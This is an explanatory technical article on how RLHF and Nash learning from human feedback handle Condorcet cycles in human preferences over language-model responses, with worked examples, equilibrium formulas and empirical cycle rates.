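# Mixed-strategy equilibria for preserving diverse human preferences when no response is majority-preferred

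## Pairwise preferences, majority cycles and model outputs

For any prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every response it could produce, and the user sees a response drawn at random from that distribution. The distribution is the model's policy for the prompt. If the prompt is "Please suggest a drink" and the only two possible responses are "Coffee" and "Tea", a policy could be 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea. With n possible responses, a policy is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1.

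After the initial training on text, developers adjust this policy by asking people (annotators) to compare responses and then making the favoured ones more likely. Annotators often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Sometimes most people prefer one response to a second, most prefer the second to a third, and most prefer the third to the first, so no response is clearly the group's choice. One proposal for this situation is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which the model spreads its probability over several responses in proportions found by solving a game.

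### Pairwise preference

For a given prompt, P(y ≻ y') is the share of people who prefer response y to response y'. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the same number as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y. If 60% prefer coffee to tea, then 40% prefer tea to coffee, and in general P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. By convention, P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Response y beats y' when a majority prefers it, meaning P(y ≻ y') > 1/2.

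The number reflects only how many people prefer one response to another. It doesn't show how strongly they feel or whether two majorities consist of the same people.

### Condorcet's paradox

In 1785 the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet observed that majorities can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. The standard illustration, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, uses three groups of equal size. Suppose a town's residents ask a model what to do with a vacant lot, and the candidate responses recommend a park, housing or a market.

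| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one third) | park | housing | market |
| B (one third) | housing | market | park |
| C (one third) | market | park | housing |

Groups A and C both rank the park above housing, so the park beats housing with 2/3 of the town. Groups A and B rank housing above the market, which is another 2/3. And groups B and C rank the market above the park, 2/3 again. The full set of pairwise preferences looks like this, with each entry giving the share of residents who prefer the row to the column:

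| | park | housing | market |
|---|---|---|---|
| park | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| housing | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| market | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A Condorcet cycle is a sequence of responses like this one, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. A majority-preferred response, or Condorcet winning response, is one that beats every other response in pairwise comparison. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other, and the town has none. Some definitions, including the encyclopedia's, also allow an alternative that ties with a rival, but the work on language models mostly uses the strict version. A cycle doesn't rule out a majority-preferred response, because three responses can form a cycle while a fourth beats all of them.

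A method that gives each response a score cannot agree with every majority in a cycle. To match the town's majorities, the park's score would have to exceed housing's, housing's would have to exceed the market's, and the market's would have to exceed the park's, which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, as long as no pair of responses splits people exactly in half, scores that agree with every majority exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

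### How RLHF turns comparisons into a policy

The most common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on scores. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and then adjust the policy so that its responses earn high rewards.

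The reward model gives each response y a number r(y). The usual link between these numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))]

The predicted split depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give an even split, a gap of about 0.69 gives a two-thirds majority, and a gap of 0.04 gives 51% against 49%. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement.

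Halpern and colleagues restate an older theorem that, with unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each response, Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by their average pairwise preference against the candidates in the comparisons. In the vacant-lot example, each of the three responses scores 2/3 against one rival and 1/3 against the other. If annotators see every pair equally often, each response averages 1/2, so all three get the same reward, and the reward model predicts even splits where the town has two-thirds majorities.

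Suppose first that developers train the policy only to maximise expected reward. The expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for individual responses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the top-scoring response (or on the top scorers, if several tie). Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that better data would not prevent it, because it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

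In practice developers add a penalty and maximise

expected reward under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise, and τ sets how much it counts. The best policy then has an explicit form, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). For any two responses this gives

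π(y)/π(y') = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] · exp((r(y) − r(y'))/τ)

The reward gap sits over τ, inside an exponential. As τ shrinks towards zero, any positive gap, however small, grows without limit, and every response below the top loses all its probability. Xiao and colleagues use a 51% to 49% split to make the point about unpenalised training. Putting the same split into the formula, with a reference policy that gives the two responses equal probability, shows how fast the penalty stops helping:

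| Penalty strength τ | Probability of the response that 51% prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 100% to more than fifteen decimal places |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe the bottom row's value, 0.001, as commonly used. They calculate that a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. This ratio applies at the optimum, and a training run can stop well short of it. Stopping early reduces the collapse but, as Xiao and colleagues note, does not change the training target.

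The penalty preserves the reference policy's tendencies. When two responses have equal rewards, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged for any positive τ. In the town with three equal groups, RLHF therefore returns the reference policy. If the earlier model recommended a park nine times out of ten, the new one does too, so the residents' views have not changed the recommendations.

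If the groups are slightly unequal, with group A at 34% of the town and groups B and C at 33% each, the majority preferences still form a cycle, at 67%, 67% and 66%, but the park now has the highest average and therefore the highest reward. Its reward is only about 0.013 higher than that of housing. With τ at 0.001 and a reference policy that treats the three responses equally, this difference makes the park roughly 600,000 times as likely as housing. The model therefore recommends the park almost every time, although 66% of the town prefers the market. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) construct a similar population in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and also find that a tiny change in group sizes determines which single response RLHF selects.

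### Rock-paper-scissors and equilibrium

Game theory has long dealt with cycles of this kind. In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose a move simultaneously; rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a tie, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

A pure strategy plays the same move every time, while a mixed strategy draws the move at random with fixed probabilities. Introductory texts such as Brilliant's *Nash Equilibrium* count a pure strategy as a special case of a mixed one, in which one move has a probability of 100%. Work on language models tends to define "mixed" more strictly. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for policies that give positive probability to more than one response.

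A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player always makes the same move, because a player who ties or loses can gain by switching to the move that beats the other player's. For example, if one player always plays rock and the other always plays paper, the rock player gains by switching to scissors. But if one player chooses each move at random a third of the time, every reply wins, ties and loses equally often, for an average of 0, so the opponent can't gain by switching. The opponent can exploit uneven probabilities. Against someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, always playing paper averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round. The only equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time.

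The table of pairwise preferences for the vacant lot defines a game of the same form. Each player picks a response, and their payoff is the share of residents who prefer that response to the other player's. The two payoffs always add up to 1, and subtracting 1/2 from each turns this into a zero-sum game without changing which strategies are best. If a policy recommends the park, housing and the market a third of the time each, it scores 1/2 against any response, so no alternative beats it on average. A policy that always recommends the park loses two to one against one that always recommends the market.

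Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which fits a model that predicts P(y ≻ y') directly from the two responses, without scoring either one separately. It then trains the policy towards the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two copies of the language model each produce a response and the payoff is that pairwise preference. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, the equilibrium is mixed if and only if no response is majority-preferred. The reason for randomising differs a little from the one in the playground game, where players randomise to keep an opponent guessing. A deployed model has no opponent, and training uses the second copy to find a policy that no other policy beats.

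### Opinions and facts

Whether collapse onto one response is a fault depends on the prompt. When a question has a correct answer, Condorcet also supplies a good argument for going with the majority. His jury theorem supposes that each person judges a factual matter independently and is right with the same probability, above one half. The majority is then right more often than any individual, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that these assumptions are demanding, and people who share a misconception violate them. But where the assumptions roughly hold, the minority answers are mostly errors, and a model loses little by dropping them. Even then, Korbak and colleagues see some use in keeping a distribution, because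 its spread can indicate how uncertain the model is.

The jury theorem does not apply to the vacant lot, because there is no correct answer for the majority to find and residents who want a market are not mistaken. A user who wants to know what people think may most need the proportions. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Because one model answers many people, a single response to a contested question reaches all of them. This is why Liu and colleagues worry that minority preferences will be suppressed mainly for prompts that ask for opinions.

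According to *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), no option gets more than 60% of the answers in 56.8% of the question–country pairs in *GlobalOpinionQA*, a dataset of survey questions and answers from people in different countries. Language models tend to understate such disagreement. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review work on a "correct answer" effect, in which models respond to nuanced questions about politics and morality with almost no variation, as though the matter were settled.

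Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, suggest that once a model's default has collapsed to one view, it can be hard to get the other by asking for it. They fine-tuned three models towards one side of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all the questions held back from training. As training went on, they also became worse at answering from the opposing side when the prompt explicitly told them to, and in most of these failures they couldn't recognise which answer expressed the opposing value. The training signal was one-sided by design, so the experiment isolates this effect but doesn't measure how strong it is in any deployed model.

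## Checking whether a majority-preferred response exists

The equilibrium mixes only when no response is majority-preferred, so the first step for a prompt is to check whether it has a majority-preferred response. Once the shares P(y ≻ y') are known for every pair, this only requires counting how many other responses each one beats by a majority.

### Reading the table of majorities

A majority-preferred response wins its whole row in the table of pairwise preferences, with every entry above 1/2 except the one against itself.

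With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but the search doesn't require comparing all of them. It starts with any response, compares it with the next one, keeps the winner, and continues to the end of the list. Every response except the final winner has lost at least once, so only the final winner can be majority-preferred. The last step is to check whether it also beats the responses it hasn't been compared with. For 100 responses, this takes fewer than 200 comparisons out of a possible 4,950.

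If the survivor loses one of these comparisons, the next step is to find the Smith set, which is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the responses divide into ranked groups in exactly one way. Each group is either a single response or a set with a cycle running through all its members, and every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one. The top group is the Smith set. It contains one response if a majority-preferred response exists and at least three otherwise, since two responses can't form a cycle. Any equilibrium of the preference game gives positive probability only to responses in this group.

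Suppose the model in the vacant-lot example can also recommend a car park or leaving the lot empty. The park, housing and the market still form a cycle, all three beat the car park, and every other option beats leaving the lot empty. The responses therefore fall into three groups: the cycle, the car park and the empty lot. We can find these groups by sorting the responses from most wins to fewest and keeping a running total of the wins. If the top k of n responses all beat the rest, they have k(n − k) wins against the rest and k(k − 1)/2 among themselves, so a group ends wherever the running total equals the sum of these two numbers.

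| Response | Wins | Running total | Total at which a group ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| park | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| housing | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| market | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| car park | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| leave empty | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The totals first match at the third row, so the Smith set is the park, housing and the market. The car park and the empty lot each form a group of one.

Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows as n² for the top group and n³ for the full decomposition. Sorting responses by wins finds all the groups in roughly n² steps, most of which go to counting the wins. Either way, the computation takes little effort compared with the human labour. If five people judge every pair among 100 responses, they make 24,750 judgements.

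All this assumes that no two responses split people exactly in half. Ties are impossible when an odd number of annotators each give a strict ranking. With an even number, two responses can tie with each other and beat all the others, leaving neither a majority-preferred response nor a cycle.

### A cycle below a winner

One response can be majority-preferred to all the others even when those others form a cycle. Any cycle rules out a reward model that matches every majority preference, but it doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is mixed.

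If there is no majority-preferred response, there must be a cycle. Start at any response and move to one that beats it. Such a response always exists, and since the list is finite, the path eventually comes back to a response it has already visited. The reverse does not hold, as this table from Liu and colleagues shows:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
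| y2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Here y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1. But y4 beats each of them, by margins as small as 51 to 49, so the only equilibrium puts all its probability on y4. A developer who tested only for cycles would wrongly expect a mixed equilibrium.

Checking every triple is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Take a cycle of four or more responses that begins y1, y2, y3, and compare y1 with y3. If y3 wins, the three form a cycle. If y1 wins, dropping y2 leaves a shorter cycle, and the step can be repeated. Counting each response's wins is even quicker. If there is no cycle, the n responses have different win counts, from n − 1 down to 0. In the table above, y1, y2 and y3 have one win each, so there is a cycle.

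### When the fitted reward misses the winner

Even when there is no cycle, reward-model training may not find the scores that match the majorities. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five labellers rank three responses y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, and the other three rank them y3, y1, y2. There is no cycle, and y3 beats each of the others three votes to two.

If labellers compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average pairwise preference. Everyone prefers y1 to y2 and 40% prefer it to y3, so y1 averages 0.7, while y3 averages only 0.6. The fitted reward model therefore predicts about 58% support for y1 over y3, when the true figure is 40%. A policy strongly optimized for this reward almost always produces y1, even though most labellers prefer y3.

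*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) includes a simulation of the same five labellers. RLHF put nearly all its probability on the response corresponding to y1. A method based on maximal lotteries, voting theorists' name for the equilibrium mixture of the pairwise majority game, put nearly all its probability on the response corresponding to y3. Both methods concentrate on a single response here, so the second method improves the choice of response but not diversity.

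A simple fix for this case is to reduce each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward, as many developers do. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted reward then ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts y3 first. However, this method discards the size of every majority and can't separate the members of a three-way cycle, which all have the same number of wins.

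When the majorities do form a cycle, the fitted reward also depends on which comparisons the developers collected, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In the town with three equal groups, suppose annotators never compare the market with the park. The remaining majorities favour the park over housing and housing over the market, so the park gets the highest reward. If annotators instead never compare the park with housing, housing gets the highest reward.

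### How often theory predicts a cycle

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so a population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew these shares at random, with every combination equally likely, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. With three responses and no ties, a cycle occurs exactly when no response is majority-preferred, so the equilibrium would be mixed in those same draws.

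For longer lists they assume a Luce model, in which each response i has a positive weight λ_i. Each labeller ranks the responses by picking a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picking from the remaining responses in the same way until none are left. Labellers rank independently. Equal weights make all rankings equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture.

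If there are at least three labellers and the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the bounds and the number of labellers. This probability approaches 1 as n grows.

A cycle can still sit below a winner, so the number that matters for mixing is the probability that a majority-preferred response exists. With m labellers and n responses it shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

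n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For m = 3 the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so a hundredfold increase in responses makes a majority-preferred one about 10 times less likely. For m = 5 it is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, and the same increase makes it about 22 times less likely. For even m the exponent is −1. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, had established the rate for odd m under impartial culture, and Liu and colleagues extended it to unequal weights.

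A rough argument for equal weights shows where the exponent comes from. For three labellers and a response y, let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the fractions of the other responses that each labeller ranks above y. The first two labellers both rank about n·u₁·u₂ responses above y, and any such response beats y. For y to be unbeaten, this product and the two others like it must be around 1 or less, so each fraction is typically at most about n^(−1/2). All three are that small with probability about n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that a winner exists is about n · n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2). For general m, each fraction has to be about n^(−1/⌈m/2⌉) or less, and the same steps give the formula.

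The limit holds even if one response has a much larger weight than the others, provided the ratio of their weights stays bounded. It also holds if some labellers, such as one in a group of five, rank arbitrarily, as long as more than half follow the model.

### Testing the assumptions

These limits keep the number of labellers fixed while the number of responses grows. If the number of labellers grows instead, the conclusion reverses. Under the Luce model, a labeller prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward log λ_i. In a large population, most people therefore prefer whichever response in a pair has the larger weight, so if the weights differ, there is no cycle and the response with the largest weight is majority-preferred. Suppose the best response has 1.5 times the weight of each of 100 rivals, so that 60% of people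 prefer it in any pairing. With 1,000 labellers, the chance that it loses the majority vote to at least one rival is below one in a million.

So the near-certain cycles result from small panels. Small panels are realistic for training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, required three to five annotators per sample. But a developer usually collects labels to learn about a much larger group of users, and a cycle among five annotators may not exist in that group (a later section covers sampling error).

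The assumption that there are many independently ranked responses is also doubtful. A language model can produce endless texts, but many are paraphrases, and Halpern and colleagues note that sampled responses tend to cluster around a few substantive answers. Under the Luce model, every resident would rank each paraphrase of "build a park" independently, whereas real residents would rank the paraphrases next to one another. If most residents want a park, every version of that answer beats every version of the others, so any cycle at the top is among park responses that differ only in wording. With such a cycle, no response is majority-preferred in the strict sense and the equilibrium mixes, but every response in the mixture recommends a park.

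Bounded weights exclude prompts where people share a strong standard of quality. If more than half of the labellers have the same first choice, such as the one correct answer to a factual question, that response wins every comparison, so adding bad answers to the list increases n without making a winner any less likely.

People may also order the options along a line, such as the number of storeys to build on the lot. Suppose each resident has an ideal height and likes options less the further they are above or below it. If the number of residents is odd, the median ideal height beats every other option. Residents whose ideal is at or below the median prefer it to any taller option, and they make up more than half of the group. The same reasoning applies to any shorter option. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) notes that when voters use a common left–right scale, a winner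 exists however the votes are distributed over the allowed rankings.

Real preferences needn't fit a line perfectly for this to work. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which voters rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did (Peru in 2011). That cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Cycles below a winner were nearly as rare, and only about 0.06% of all triples of parties or candidates formed a cycle. They argue that cycles are rare because voters mostly judge parties by ideological distance, so few people rank the middle option of three last. In the closely fought 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents ranked the three leading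 parties in an order that fitted a line.

National elections have around nine options at most, and the surveys averaged about 1,730 respondents, so they are at the favourable end. Other kinds of vote look different:

| Data | Share with a majority-preferred option |
|---|---|
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | 98.7% |
| Real-world elections and rankings of many kinds | 86% |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.6% |
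| Rankings of cities | 37% |

The Scottish and online figures come from *BallotRank* (2026), and the other two from *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022). Ties explain part of the shortfall, since in a further 28% of the city rankings, some city loses to no other but ties with at least one. About a third still have no unbeaten city. One plausible reason is that the rankings of a city depend on many separate qualities, which don't line up along one scale. Rankings of open-ended advice from a language model may be more like these than like votes in a national election.

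### Measured cycles in people's preferences over model outputs

The most direct recent measurements come from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which professional designers compared graphic designs from four image generators. Two panels of five designers judged nine criteria between them, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. For every prompt, Zhu and colleagues checked whether the majority preferences from the five rankings formed a cycle. They did the same with groups of four items and five raters drawn from existing datasets.

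| What people ranked | Cases with a cycle |
|---|---|
| AI images in a photographic style, best four generators | 6.0% |
| AI graphic designs, lowest and highest of nine criteria | 6.2% and 15.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings, for comparison | 21.1% |

Human preferences over model outputs can therefore form cycles, but do so in a minority of cases and less often than chance would produce. The difference from chance was statistically significant for four of the nine design criteria.

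Zhu and colleagues counted every cycle, including any below a majority-preferred image, so the share of prompts where an equilibrium would mix is probably lower than the rates in the table. If five people rank four items at random, no item is majority-preferred about 14% of the time, so roughly a third of the 21.1% are cycles below a majority-preferred item. Nearly half of the pairs in the design data split the panel three to two, so one designer changing their mind could create or remove many of the cycles.

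Zhu and colleagues conclude from the low rates that the designers share a weak common ordering and that there are no factions with opposing tastes. The low rates don't establish that there are no factions. If 51% of people hold one ranking and 49% hold its exact reverse, the majority preferences match the larger group's ranking, so there is no cycle. A deeply divided population can therefore still have a majority-preferred response, in which case the equilibrium gives the minority nothing.

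Comparable measurements for text are scarce, but suitable data now exist. In the CoVal dataset, people rank four AI-generated responses to ethical prompts. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) turns these rankings into 319 small elections to study which responses people would accept, and the same elections could be checked for cycles. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset with 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated. Its creators deliberately sampled candidate responses that differ from one another, which should reduce the problem of paraphrases.

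Some papers train on cyclic preferences that nobody expressed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, takes responses rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and picks three such that the first beats the second on one quality, the second beats the third on another, and the third beats the first on yet another. This is a good way to test whether a preference model can represent a cycle, but it doesn't show how common cycles are.

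### Cycles among AI judges and among whole models

Developers often use a language model in place of human annotators, and these judges also produce cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three such judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of the testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports cycles in up to 6.7% of samples and attributes them mainly to random error. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that such inconsistencies can make model rankings depend on which baseline the judge compares the models with.

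These percentages look similar to the human ones, but the cycles come from a single judge's inconsistent verdicts, not from disagreement between people as the human cycles do. If a developer trains on these verdicts, the equilibrium may be a mixture that reflects the judge's errors rather than any disagreement among people.

Comparisons between whole models are even less direct evidence of whether a majority-preferred response exists. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats benchmark measurements as voters and finds at least one cycle among models in 51 of 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The measurements include running time and output length, and a subject counts if any three measurements produce a cycle, so a high count is unsurprising.

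*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human votes from LMArena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. With all votes pooled, the maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pooling across prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts, so this result doesn't show that a typical prompt has a majority-preferred response.

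Their paper also contains an invented example that applies equally to responses. English-speaking users prefer option 1 to both others by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking users' preferences form a cycle with majorities of the same size, in which option 3 beats option 1. When the two groups are pooled, option 1 beats option 3 only if English speakers are more than half of the total. Above half, option 1 is majority-preferred, and below half there is a cycle, so the result of the check depends on whose preferences the developer counts.

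## Why the policy should mix when majorities cycle, and how to compute the mixture

If no response is majority-preferred, then for any single response a model gives, there is another that most people prefer. A policy can avoid this on average by mixing responses in the right proportions. These proportions are an equilibrium of the preference game, and a short formula gives them for a cycle of three responses.

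### The preference game

In the NLHF game of Munos and colleagues, one player chooses a policy π and the other a policy π'. The first player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response from π:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) · π'(y') · P(y ≻ y'), summed over all pairs of responses y and y'

The other player receives the rest, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). Call P(π ≻ π') the win rate of π against π'. NLHF looks for the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible:

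max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The payoff is the pairwise preference, although other functions of it could also work. In practice, both players also face a KL penalty. The results below hold in the limit where that penalty goes to zero, which is the case Liu and colleagues study. Training covers many prompts at once, but a policy can treat each prompt separately, so we can solve the game one prompt at a time.

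No policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2, because the opponent can copy it, and two identical policies each win half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees 1/2. By the theorem, the highest win rate v that one player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate the other can hold them to. Both players have the same options, so the opponent can also guarantee v, which holds the first player to 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2.

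If both players use a policy with this guarantee, each gets exactly 1/2 and neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every response or mixture of responses. At any equilibrium, each player gets at least 1/2, since copying the other would secure that much, and the payoffs add up to 1, so both get exactly 1/2. If one player's policy won less than half the time against some response, the other player would gain by switching to that response. Testing a policy against single responses is enough, because its win rate against a mixture is a weighted average of its win rates against the responses in that mixture.

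### Why a single response cannot be the equilibrium

Liu and colleagues' theorem, that without ties a pure equilibrium exists exactly when a majority-preferred response exists, follows from this guarantee.

Suppose y* is majority-preferred. A policy that always produces y* wins more than half the time against every other response and exactly half the time against y*, so it is an equilibrium policy. It is the only one, because any policy that sometimes produces another response wins less than half the time against y* on those occasions and exactly half the time on the rest, so its win rate against y* is below 1/2.

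If always producing some response y is an equilibrium policy, then P(y ≻ y') is at least 1/2 for every other response y'. Without ties, it is strictly greater than 1/2, so y is majority-preferred. So when no response is majority-preferred, every equilibrium policy must be mixed, and the minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

Liu and colleagues note that Duersch and co-authors proved a similar result in 2012 for symmetric zero-sum games in general, but did not show that the pure equilibrium is unique. Uniqueness depends on there being no ties. If the only two responses split people exactly in half, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium policy.

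### The solution for three responses

The majority margin of y over y' is P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y), so a 65% majority has a margin of 0.3, or 30 points. A policy wins at least half the time against a response if and only if its average margin over that response is zero or more.

Take a cycle in which y1 beats y2 by a margin a, y2 beats y3 by b, and y3 beats y1 by c. If the policy gives the three responses probabilities p1, p2 and p3, its average margins are:

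- against y1: c·p3 − a·p2
- against y2: a·p1 − b·p3
- against y3: b·p2 − c·p1

At an equilibrium, none of these can be negative. Multiply the line for y1 by b, the line for y2 by c and the line for y3 by a, and add the results. Every term cancels, so the total is zero. Since a, b and c are positive, each line must itself be zero, which gives

p1 : p2 : p3 = b : c : a

Each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. This policy is unique and gives all three responses positive probability.

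Suppose the groups in the vacant-lot example have different sizes. Group A, with 45% of residents, ranks the park (y1) first, then housing (y2), then the market (y3). Group B, with 35%, ranks housing, market, park. Group C, with 20%, ranks market, park, housing. The majorities still form a cycle:

| Majority | Share | Margin | Remaining response | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| housing over market | 80% | 60 points | park | 0.6 |
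| market over park | 55% | 10 points | housing | 0.1 |
| park over housing | 65% | 30 points | market | 0.3 |

The margins add up to 100 points, so dividing by the total gives the probabilities directly. To check the result, multiply each response's probability by its pairwise preference against the opponent and add:

| Opponent | From park | From housing | From market | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
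| park | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.300 | 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035 | 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 | 0.5 |
| housing | 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.390 | 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.050 | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.5 |
| market | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.270 | 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.080 | 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.150 | 0.5 |

The proportions are chosen so that the policy's wins and losses against each option balance. The park beats housing by 30 points and the market loses to housing by 60, so the policy needs twice as much park as market to break even against housing. The market beats the park by 10 points and housing loses to the park by 30, so the policy needs three times as much market as housing to break even against the park.

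These probabilities differ from the group shares of 45%, 35% and 20%. In a smaller example from *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), two alternatives are the first choice of equally many people but get different probabilities. Two people rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks *c*, *a*, *b*. Alternative *b* beats *c* by four votes to one, while the other two majorities are three to two. The formula assigns a probability of 3/5 to *a* and 1/5 each to *b* and *c*.

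The formula also reproduces the equilibrium that Munos and colleagues give for their population of three types. Each type has a preference between only two of the three responses, so the margin for a pair is the share of people who care about that pair. Each response's probability is then the share of people whose preference doesn't involve it.

### Longer lists

For n responses, a linear programme finds the mixture. Its unknowns are the probabilities p1 to pn and the guaranteed win rate v:

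- maximise v
- subject to Σ pi · P(yi ≻ yj) ≥ v for every response yj, summing over i
- with every pi at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

The best v is always 1/2, so a solver can fix v at 1/2 and look for any probabilities that meet the constraints. Standard methods do this in time polynomial in n. Finding the Smith set first makes the problem smaller, since every response outside it has probability zero.

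Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example with four alternatives. A hundred delegates choose among budget proposals A, B, C and D, and the majorities are as follows:

| Majority | Delegates out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A over B | 70 |
| B over C | 55 |
| C over A | 55 |
| A over D | 90 |
| C over D | 90 |
| D over B | 55 |

A, B and C form a cycle with margins of 40, 10 and 10, so the three-response formula gives A and B probability 1/6 each and C 2/3. This mixture has a win rate of 82.5% against D, so it meets all four constraints with D at probability 0. Counting wins alone would not have ruled D out, because D beats B and belongs to the Smith set.

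If an odd number of people each give a strict ranking, the solution is unique. With an even number, there can be several solutions, and any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

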